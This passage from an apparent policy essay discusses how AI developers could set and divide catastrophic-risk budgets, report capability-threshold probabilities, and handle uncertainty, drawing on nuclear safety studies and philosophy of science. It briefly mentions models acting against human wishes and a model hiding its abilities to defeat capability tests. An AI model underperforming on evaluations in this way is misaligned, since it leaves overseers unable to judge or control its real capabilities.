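| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI helps half of non-experts | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |

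(The institute's figures of 0.3% are baseline forecasts, which did not assume that AI lacked the ability.)

With Righetti's figures, a threshold probability of 20% gives a total risk of 0.2 × 1.0% + 0.8 × 0.15%, or 0.32%. The model's possible ability adds 0.17 percentage points to the 0.15% baseline. A developer that budgeted for an increase of at most 0.1 points would need safeguards that removed just over two-fifths of the added risk.

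But his central estimate of 1.0% has a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. If the baseline stayed at 0.15% and the true figure were 13%, the budget would allow a threshold probability of less than 1%. If the true figure were close to 0.15%, the budget would allow any threshold probability. A developer could learn much more about the risk from a better estimate of what attackers would do with the capability than from spending months narrowing its threshold probability from 10–30% to 20%.

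A developer that uses such a range should count the average over the whole range, not just the central estimate. The 5% chance that the true figure is 13% or more adds at least 0.65 percentage points to the average, so the risk to count against the budget is well above what the table suggests.

In the institute's forecasts for the influenza scenario, safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI adds, or about 89%, which is close to the 90% in the worked example. But these safeguards include a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI developer can't impose that requirement, so it shouldn't credit the whole reduction to its own refusals and classifiers.

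The increase is also hard to attribute to one ability. A forecaster who assumes that AI matches top virologists will probably assume that it has improved in other ways too, and the 1.5% will reflect those improvements. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, yet the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Perhaps the experts underestimated AI, or perhaps the test was easier than they thought. The 1.5% would still be a good guide to the risk once AI had passed the test, but only in the first case. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, opinions about a comparable outbreak in 2028 still varied widely.

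Anterola and colleagues wanted a limit that an auditor could check, but the biological evidence is too weak to support one. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards can rely on weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic's February Risk Report cites Righetti's work to support its statement that AI could materially increase the likelihood of attacks.

### Dividing a budget

Rocket launch rules are a small example of how to divide a risk limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the others would have failed the old rules but would pass the new one.

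An AI developer with a budget of 0.1% could similarly allot 0.04% to biological weapons, 0.03% to cyberattacks and 0.02% to models acting against human wishes, and keep 0.01% for dangers that nobody has modelled. If it set only a combined limit, it could instead reduce whichever risk was easiest to reduce. But an optimistic estimate for one threat would then allow more risk from the others. When some estimates are as poor as those for biology, separate limits seem safer.

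A developer could also divide the budget by component. *CENTRY* (2026) sets maximum risks for an AI system's data, hardware and models, adds them up to get the total budget, and continually updates estimates of how much of the budget each component is using. This would help an engineer find the component that needs attention. For a dangerous capability, however, separating data from models is somewhat artificial, because a model gets much of its capability from its training data.

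Different groups of users may also need separate shares of the risk budget. In February, Anthropic allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. A few hundred other users had exemptions, and government staff with security clearances could use a version without classifiers on isolated networks. Anthropic vetted these users, so each may pose very little risk. But the safeguards that remove 90% of the risk from the public don't protect against exempt users, so the developer has to estimate the risk from them separately.

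Koessler and colleagues suggest that a budget period of 12 months would suit companies' planning, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A model released this year could therefore use up part of a later year's budget. If the developer publishes the weights, it can never withdraw the model, which will count against the budget every year until better defences make it harmless.

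Dividing a budget among companies is probably the hardest part. If society accepts a total risk of 0.1% a year from five similar developers, each might get 0.02%. The developer in the worked example reduced its risk to 0.04%, which would be twice its share. A sixth developer would reduce everyone's share, so the existing five would have a reason to keep it out. Giving larger shares to companies with more users would reflect the benefits they provide, but it would also favour companies that are already large.

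### Who could set the limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because most of the harm would fall on people outside AI companies. They still want companies to set their own thresholds in the meantime, since a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states that level.

Existing laws leave most of this to the companies. SB 53 specifies how severe a catastrophe has to be (for example, more than 50 deaths), but not how probable it may be. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code doesn't define that term, and experts don't agree on what it would mean.

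A regulator could choose a limit by looking at the risks people already accept, by copying another industry, or by comparing costs and benefits. Copying is the most common method, but existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the loosest of those limits is 1,000 times stricter than a budget of 0.1% a year for an AI catastrophe, which could kill far more people. Those limits mostly apply to one site or activity, and AI may bring much larger benefits than a chemical plant, but anyone who proposes 0.1% should explain why AI should be allowed so much more risk.

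Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. In Britain, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US regulators use safety goals to judge whether to impose new general requirements on plants. Regulators therefore use probabilities to help set the rules that operators follow, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

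The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each is, a method US regulators first applied on a large scale in 1975. Even those estimates have sometimes been badly wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything. One of the most important unknowns for AI is how many people will try to misuse it, which a nuclear regulator doesn't usually have to guess about a plant.

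### Harm below the limit

Some critics object that a budget gives a company permission to cause harm up to the limit. A developer at 0.04% could drop some safeguards, let the risk rise to 0.09%, and still say it had met its standard.

Many industries deal with this by using two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until further reductions would cost "grossly disproportionate" amounts relative to their benefit. Suppose another safeguard would cut the developer's risk from 0.04% to 0.01% a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $300 million a year, so a developer that could add it for $10 million would have to, even though its risk was already well below 0.1%. This rule removes the incentive to use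 up the budget, but Koessler and colleagues report complaints that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and discourages innovation.

A more fundamental version of the objection is that some harms are unacceptable at any probability. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapons instead of limiting the risk from them. A law could similarly prohibit an action, such as releasing a model above a certain threshold without safeguards. But prohibiting the risk itself can't work, because no amount of testing brings a threshold probability down to zero. Someone who rejects every budget above zero would have to forbid any model that might conceivably have the ability, or else accept a small risk without saying how small.

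### Marginal and absolute risk

A budget can cover either the total risk of some harm or only the marginal risk, which is the part that AI adds. Where the danger existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal risk. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, so the baseline alone would be three times a total-risk budget of 0.1%. Marginal risk should be stated in percentage points, because a relative increase can mislead. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

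Marginal risk is problematic because it depends on what other companies do. Suppose five developers each offer an equally capable model without safeguards, together creating a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and an attacker needs only one of the models. If any one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the risk would still be 2%. Each developer could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and the five figures would add up to zero, even though the total risk is 2%. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could all behave recklessly in this way, partly because each expects the others to.

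Anthropic also reports what the total risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. In this example, that figure would be 2% for all five companies, so none could use its competitors' risk to excuse its own. This figure is fairer for judging a company's conduct against a budget, but it can mislead. A company with excellent safeguards would report a low figure even if its competitors had none and the actual danger was high.

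The marginal figure is still the right one for predicting what a single company's decision will change. If one of the five developers withheld its model, its customers would lose the benefits and the public would be no safer. A regulator with authority over all five could instead require each to adopt safeguards that remove 95% of the risk. This would reduce the total from 2% to about 0.1% if attackers who failed with one model also failed with the others. If four complied and the fifth did not, the risk would stay at 2%.

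## The objection that a number would be falsely precise

If a developer publishes a 12% chance that its model is above a capability threshold, readers may mistake the figure for something like a laboratory measurement. Intelligence analysts have long avoided numbers for this reason. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) quotes the US National Intelligence Council, which wrote in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

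The objection combines several claims. Some critics hold that nobody can assign a probability to an event without records of how often similar events have happened. Others expect that experts will disagree too widely for any figure to mean much, or that readers will mistake a guess for a measurement. Another concern is that when an estimated probability is very small, the analysis behind it is more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. The evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

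### Probabilities without frequency data

Nobody has a record of how often models like the newest one turned out to be above a threshold. John Stuart Mill thought probability estimates had no real value without large amounts of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of such questions, "We simply do not know." If they were right, a figure of 12% would be meaningless, and rounding it to 10% wouldn't help.

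Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the opposing view, that every event is unique in some way and that what counts as a similar event depends on the comparison. A new model is unique, but it is also the latest in a developer's series and one of many models that have passed a certain test. An evaluator can start from either comparison, though choosing between them takes judgement.

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, estimated the probability that a reactor's core would melt, which had never happened in a commercial reactor. The team traced the consequences of each initial fault forward and the causes of each failure backward, and gave every step a probability. Where they had no data, they used engineers' opinions.

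The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked seven specialists, including some critics of the study, to review it. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that using such opinions was "necessary and appropriate". They pointed to horse racing, where the final odds are only the opinions of experienced people but closely match the results over the long run. The engineers had given opinions only about individual steps, not about the overall chance of a core melt. The reviewers wanted extra caution about events that nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

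By that standard, a virologist's estimate of how often novices fail at a laboratory procedure is reasonable evidence, because she has watched novices fail. Her estimate of how many people would attempt an attack is much weaker evidence.

Even one observed failure can help in estimating a probability. In 659 reactor-years of operation, inspectors found one emergency shutdown system that didn't work, a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a broken system would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that it was broken when operators needed it was roughly 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times the Rasmussen team's estimate.

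### How much accuracy rounding removes

If the digits in expert forecasts were only noise, rounding the forecasts would not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Many of these questions were poorly suited to statistical models.

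The researchers sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in error, with the median across questions in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven categories that US intelligence agencies use | Three equal categories | Two equal categories |
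|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% (0.9%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

(The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were tiny to begin with.)

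A yes-or-no verdict is closest to the last column, and a choice between "ruled out", "cannot rule out" and "crossed" is closest to the column before it. The comparison is loose because a developer's categories wouldn't be equally wide. Still, even untrained people's forecasts contained more information than two or three categories could express. Seven categories kept nearly all the information in most people's forecasts, so the difference between 12% and 10% would rarely matter. The forecasters seem to have sensed this, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

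Developers could probably train staff to make useful distinctions between probabilities. People who had taken a one-hour course in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than others. Education and numeracy made little difference.

The results give less support for precise numbers at low probabilities, which matter most for ruling out a capability. When the researchers divided the scale into seven equal categories, rounding every forecast from 0 to 14% to the middle of that range increased the average error by 3.4% but slightly reduced the median error. Under another scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved the scores. So the difference between 2% and 10% from an ordinary forecaster may carry very little information. Superforecasters did make useful distinctions in that range, since rounding raised their average error there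 by 86%.

The tournament also differed from AI evaluation in important ways. Its participants were volunteers who made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. Every question had a clear answer, whereas a developer rarely learns whether a threshold probability was right. Friedman and colleagues expect people to judge the present better than the future, which would favour threshold probabilities, but their data can't confirm that expectation.

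A developer that withholds its probability estimate still relies on it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds. Omitting the figure avoided false precision, but it did not make the estimate any better founded, and it prevented Kennedy from questioning the estimate.

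### Disagreement, hidden assumptions and the Rasmussen study

Expert disagreement is a more serious problem, because the choice between equally defensible assumptions can change a result greatly. The Rasmussen team's estimate for three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, is an extreme case. If rods fail independently and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, the chance is one in a million. The team assumed the truth lay between these figures and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

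The *Reactor Safety Study* claimed that its final probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five. The reviewers were sure that five was too small, but couldn't say what the factor should be or whether the estimates were too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an industry report's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

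Even so, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. It had identified which kinds of accident mattered most, including small leaks and human error, and the reviewers complained that regulators had done too little with those findings. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone had shown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the overall figure, according to a passage quoted by WISE International, a campaign group. But it kept the method, and in 1989 it published a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the original.

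This history suggests that AI developers should show how each disputed assumption affects the result. Radiation experts, for example, disagreed about the dose that would kill half the people who received it, even with good medical care. The Rasmussen team used 510 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and the reviewers heard estimates from 400 to 600. Using 400 would have roughly doubled the predicted deaths, and 600 would have halved them. That disagreement affected the result far less than the choice of how to average two guesses about control rods. A developer could similarly report a 10% probability that its model has crossed the capability threshold if the tests drew out the model's full ability, and 25% if they didn't.

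Some people misused the Rasmussen study by treating its figures as settled. Its executive summary, which policymakers and the public read far more than the rest, put too little emphasis on the uncertainty. This misuse is a good reason to print the range in the same sentence as the estimate, but a weaker reason to publish no estimate. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that people often claim precise probabilities mislead decision-makers but have rarely tested the claim rigorously.

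### When the analysis itself may be wrong

As the earlier arithmetic on Anthropic's misalignment rating showed, doubt about an argument can raise a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. If X is the event and A is the claim that the analysis is sound, the analysis gives only P(X if A), and the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

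In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the overall probability of the catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure.

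Suppose instead that the report puts the risk at one in a million, again with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening when the report is flawed, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the reported risk. If the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the report is flawed, the possible flaw just doubles the risk. The possible flaw therefore dominates the total risk only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely when the report is flawed.

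A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

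Safety studies have contained errors too. One analysis of a particle collider in New York State put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Correcting this mistake put the estimated risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes another analysis in which physicists changed an upper limit from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 after a critic pointed out problems.

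The same formula limits how strongly a developer can rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer would put the threshold probability at 20% if its whole analysis were worthless. The table gives the overall probability for three results of the analysis and three chances that it is flawed.

| Threshold probability if the analysis is sound | 1% chance of a flaw | 5% chance of a flaw | 10% chance of a flaw |
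|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The first two rows are almost the same, although one analysis reports a probability 100 times as high as the other. In the earlier example with three actions, safeguards were worth using above a probability of 1.25%, so a 10% chance of a flaw would justify them however good the test results looked. To claim a threshold probability below 0.1%, the developer would need a chance of a flaw below 0.5%, which few evaluations of a leading model could support.

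The bottom row hardly changes, so this argument has little effect on the middling probabilities that developers find hardest to judge. Developers can also still rule out some capabilities. For a small, old model, the threshold probability might be only 0.1% without any analysis, and a 5% chance of a flaw would then add 0.005 percentage points.

A second, independent argument helps, as it does in safety cases. If each argument had a 5% chance of a flaw, the possible flaws would add only 0.05% in the table's example. Physicists gave two arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The first was that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. The second was that if such black holes didn't evaporate and could quickly consume the Earth, those created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. AI developers might similarly combine a test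 of laboratory knowledge with an uplift trial, although a model that hid its abilities could defeat both.

Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid this problem. A developer that writes "ruled out" depends on the same analysis, and readers can't tell whether the developer considered the chance that the analysis is flawed. The objection is strong, however, against a tiny probability that leaves out that chance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the Geneva collider's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure an argument is sound.

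### Ranges instead of single numbers

An imprecise probability is a belief stated as a range because the evidence doesn't single out one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has one exact probability. Every member updates when new evidence arrives. With the proxy evaluation from the earlier example of Bayesian updating, a range of 5% to 50% becomes 11% to 69% if the model passes and 0.9% to 14% if it fails.

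The objection to publishing 12% is close to the philosopher Mark Kaplan's complaint about precise probabilities. He objects to them because he thinks that anyone who insists on them when the evidence is thin is "not giving evidence its due", not because exact numbers are too hard for people to produce. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, adds that thinking harder can't make up for missing information, so we may have to keep a range until new evidence arrives.

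In a standard example, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue", because they prefer known odds to unknown ones. No single probability of blue explains both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3.

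### When the range includes the break-even probability

A wide range is often good enough for a decision. In the three-action example, the developer should use safeguards at any probability between 1.25% and 50% and withhold the model above 50%. If the developer's estimate ranges from 3% to 40%, every member of the imaginary committee recommends safeguards, so it gains nothing from arguing about the exact number.

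A range of 20% to 70% is harder. At 20%, releasing the model with safeguards has an expected cost of 5 and withholding it costs 11. At 70%, safeguards have an expected cost of 15 and withholding still costs 11. The choice now depends on how the developer treats the range:

| Rule | Choice for a range of 20% to 70% |
|---|---|
| Allow any action that is best at some probability in the range (a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi) | Either safeguards or withholding |
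| Choose the action with the lowest expected cost at its worst point in the range | Withholding (11 against 15) |
| Use the midpoint, 45% | Safeguards (10 against 11) |

None of these rules is obviously right, so a developer should commit to one before it sees the range. Otherwise it could choose whichever rule favours release. Hill (2018) defends an approach that also considers how confident decision-makers are in their beliefs. For instance, a safety board might use a fairly narrow range when deciding on a precaution it can easily reverse. When a mistake could be catastrophic, it might use a wider range that the board is almost certain contains the right answer.

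A range also shows which research would help. If another study narrowed 20–70% to 20–45%, all three rules would recommend safeguards. Narrowing 3–40% to 10–20% would cost money without changing any rule's recommendation.

Critics worry that very wide ranges lead to paralysis. With a range of 0.5% to 90%, each of the three actions is best at some probability in the range, so Levi's rule allows all of them. A developer could release the model without safeguards and truthfully say that it followed the rule. The worst-case rule gives an answer, but it requires the developer to withhold any model whose range extends above 50%, however weak the evidence for the top of the range. The developer would then have a strong reason to lower the top, and its opponents would have a reason to raise it.

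*Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (Vallinder) discusses cases where new evidence can't narrow the range either. Suppose the range starts with every probability between 0 and 100%. A committee member who starts at 99.9999% is still above 99% after the model fails five independent tests like the earlier one, and there is always another member who started even higher, so the range never shrinks. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that many kinds of imprecise belief don't have this problem. The range of 5% to 50%, for example, did move. But to avoid the problem, assessors have to exclude extreme starting points, which again takes judgement.

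The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that ranges can also lead to foolish series of choices. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, followed by a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% could refuse both, because each bet loses money on average at one end of that range. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes Elga's conclusion. Ranges also don't make hard choices easy. Even Bradley, who prefers imprecise probabilities, concluded in his thesis that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult".

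So the objection holds for a bare "12.3%", and even more clearly for a bare "0.001%". It is much weaker against a statement such as "about 10%, plausibly 3% to 30%, including the chance that our tests are flawed". The hardest case is when an honest range runs from below 1.25% to above 50%, as it might for some biological capabilities. The developer then can't use the estimate to choose an action, and has to explain which rule it used instead. A yes-or-no verdict would rest on the same poor evidence, but readers wouldn't know how much uncertainty remained.

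## Whether to report a belief, give a verdict or keep a commitment

A developer that has an honest range for its model still has to decide what to tell people. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should accept hypotheses or only say how probable they are. Their arguments also apply to AI evaluations, with the complication that an AI developer both assesses the evidence and acts on it.

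### Rudner's argument that accepting a claim requires a value judgement

The modern dispute usually starts from a six-page essay by Rudner (1953), *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets out its argument in four steps:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
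2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that its probability is high enough.
3. Deciding what is high enough requires a value judgement.
4. So scientists make value judgements in their role as scientists.

No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would want far more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians face the same choice when they pick an error rate for a test. They commonly use 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and a textbook Rudner quotes says there is "nothing sacred" about those values.

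He argued that a scientist can't avoid choosing a standard of proof, because without one she can't accept anything. This differs from the familiar point that scientists have biases or choose their topics for moral reasons. His opponents could answer that point by saying that good scientists try to suppress their biases and that the choice of topic comes before the science.

When an AI developer rules a capability out, it accepts the hypothesis that its model is below the threshold. The value judgement is the choice of a cut-off *r*, the highest probability of being wrong that the developer is willing to ignore. Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off. He also wondered whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Outsiders could ask AI developers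 what their *r* is and whether they have ever asked themselves that.

He thought scientists who make these judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control, and that to be objective they must state openly and precisely the values they use. The advice matters more for an AI developer than for most laboratories, because other people would bear most of the harm from a lax standard.

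### Jeffrey's answer

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them, and leave decisions to the people who act on those probabilities.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Suppose tests give a 99% probability that the batch is safe. A vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey might need only 95%, while a doctor vaccinating children might need 99.99%. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe misleads the doctor, but rejecting it misleads the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would give the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both of them the 99% probability or make a separate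 decision for each use.

He also denied that people who act on a claim have thereby accepted it. A skater can step onto a frozen lake because she thinks the skating is worth the risk, without being certain that the ice will hold. Developers make this distinction when they write that they "treat" a model as High, although they don't say how likely they think it is that the model has that level of capability.

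An AI developer is like the vaccine scientist when it reports to outside readers, who have different stakes in the answer. But it is also like the doctor, because it has to decide whether to release the model. Reporting a probability doesn't relieve it of the value judgement in that decision.

The company could still separate judging the evidence from deciding what to do. Its evaluators would give the safety board a probability, and the board would choose the action and record how bad it had assumed each possible mistake would be. Evaluators asked for a yes or no know that a yes may cancel a launch, so they may let the launch influence how they judge the evidence. Asking them for a probability makes that influence easier to notice. The separation would be incomplete, since the evaluators and the board work for the same company.

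Jeffrey admitted that his view had "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and scientists would find even such a theory hard to apply. It also doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, without giving their probability.

### Whether a probability is itself a verdict

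Others had made this proposal before Jeffrey, and Rudner answered it in 1953. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Acceptance requires a value judgement, so determining the probability requires one too. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability, but he considered the objection one of the weightiest he faced.

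The reply works for private beliefs. Someone can be willing to bet at 4 to 1 without having accepted the sentence "my probability is 80%". It works less well for a published number, because someone has to choose the number and decide when to stop collecting evidence. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, strengthens Rudner's rejoinder by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose a developer's evidence supports anything from 10% to 14%. Publishing 14% protects the public if the danger is real, and publishing 10% protects the developer's customers from a needless restriction. An evaluator who picks one has weighed those errors, knowingly or not.

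Steele also drops Rudner's assumption that scientists must report either acceptance or rejection, and argues that advisers make value judgements even when they report in another form. For example, suppose "very unlikely" covers probabilities up to 10%, and an assessor puts the probability at about 10%, give or take a few points. She has to choose between "very unlikely" and the next term up. If understating the danger would be the worse mistake, she should choose the higher term, and her choice then reflects her values as well as her evidence.

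Rudner seems right that reporting a probability doesn't eliminate value judgements, though doing so makes them much smaller. Choosing 14% over 10% changes the best action only for readers whose break-even probabilities lie between those figures. A yes-or-no verdict has only two possible values, so choosing yes over no can change the best action for everyone who relies on it.

### Betz's defence of hedged reports

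Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that advisers can avoid even the small value judgements. He says the argument from Rudner onward assumes that advisers must answer policymakers with unhedged statements, such as "dioxins cause cancer". They can instead hedge by reporting a range, running the analysis with several models, or stating a conclusion that depends on an explicit assumption. Unlike Jeffrey, he doesn't require them to give a probability.

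His example is guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the poorest, scientists barely understand the process and should say so. As their knowledge improves, they can give the direction of an effect, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. Under this approach, a developer might publish a probability for a cybersecurity capability but only a range for a biological one.

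The philosopher Heather Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is again a moral judgement. Betz quotes this objection and answers that an adviser can keep weakening the statement until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns, at which point nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

The answer is hard to fault as logic, but a report that avoids every value judgement may not help a minister who has to decide something. One of Betz's examples of a safely weak statement is "We have not been able to refute, that …", and AI developers already use nearly the same phrase, "we cannot rule it out". The phrase is so weak that it is almost certain to be true when a developer uses it, and it therefore conveys very little. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply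 to Betz, argues that even the climate panel must still "translate" its claims.

Conditional statements are the most useful part of his proposal. An example is giving one probability that the model has the capability if the tests drew out its full ability, and another if they did not. Such statements are informative and let readers judge the disputed assumption for themselves.

Betz defends value-free advice on democratic grounds. He thinks legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should choose a society's goals. But an AI developer's evaluators, however carefully they hedge, report to unelected executives, who decide how much risk the public will bear. Hedged reports serve Betz's purpose only if someone outside the company reads them and has the power to act.

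### The case for a fixed line

Many people who want developers to give plain verdicts worry that a company will break its promises, a problem none of these philosophers was concerned with. They think a capability threshold is mainly meant to make a company do later what it would rather not do, and only secondarily to describe the model accurately. If a company's policy is to withhold any model that crosses a threshold, and it announces that a model has crossed, anyone can see whether it withheld the model. If the company instead announces a probability of 55%, its executives can still argue that the benefits are large, the safeguards are good and the estimate is probably a little high.

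Mowshowitz defends if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance to do Y if X happens. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people who are rushing to release a model will find reasons why it shouldn't. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, since companies won't adopt strict rules that they can never loosen. But he wants changes to require much stronger justification, particularly when a release is pending, and he thinks companies should follow a rule that has come to look mistaken even when doing so puts them at a real disadvantage.

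Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that public anger is what enforces a voluntary promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its promise. If everyone excused a company whenever it had a sensible reason to change its mind, no promise would restrain it.

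The same essay reports that Chris Painter of METR feared moving away from binary thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Published probabilities would make the rise visible, but they wouldn't settle at which model the company should have stopped. GovAI similarly argues that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, whereas a risk report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies deployment would not cause the same reaction.

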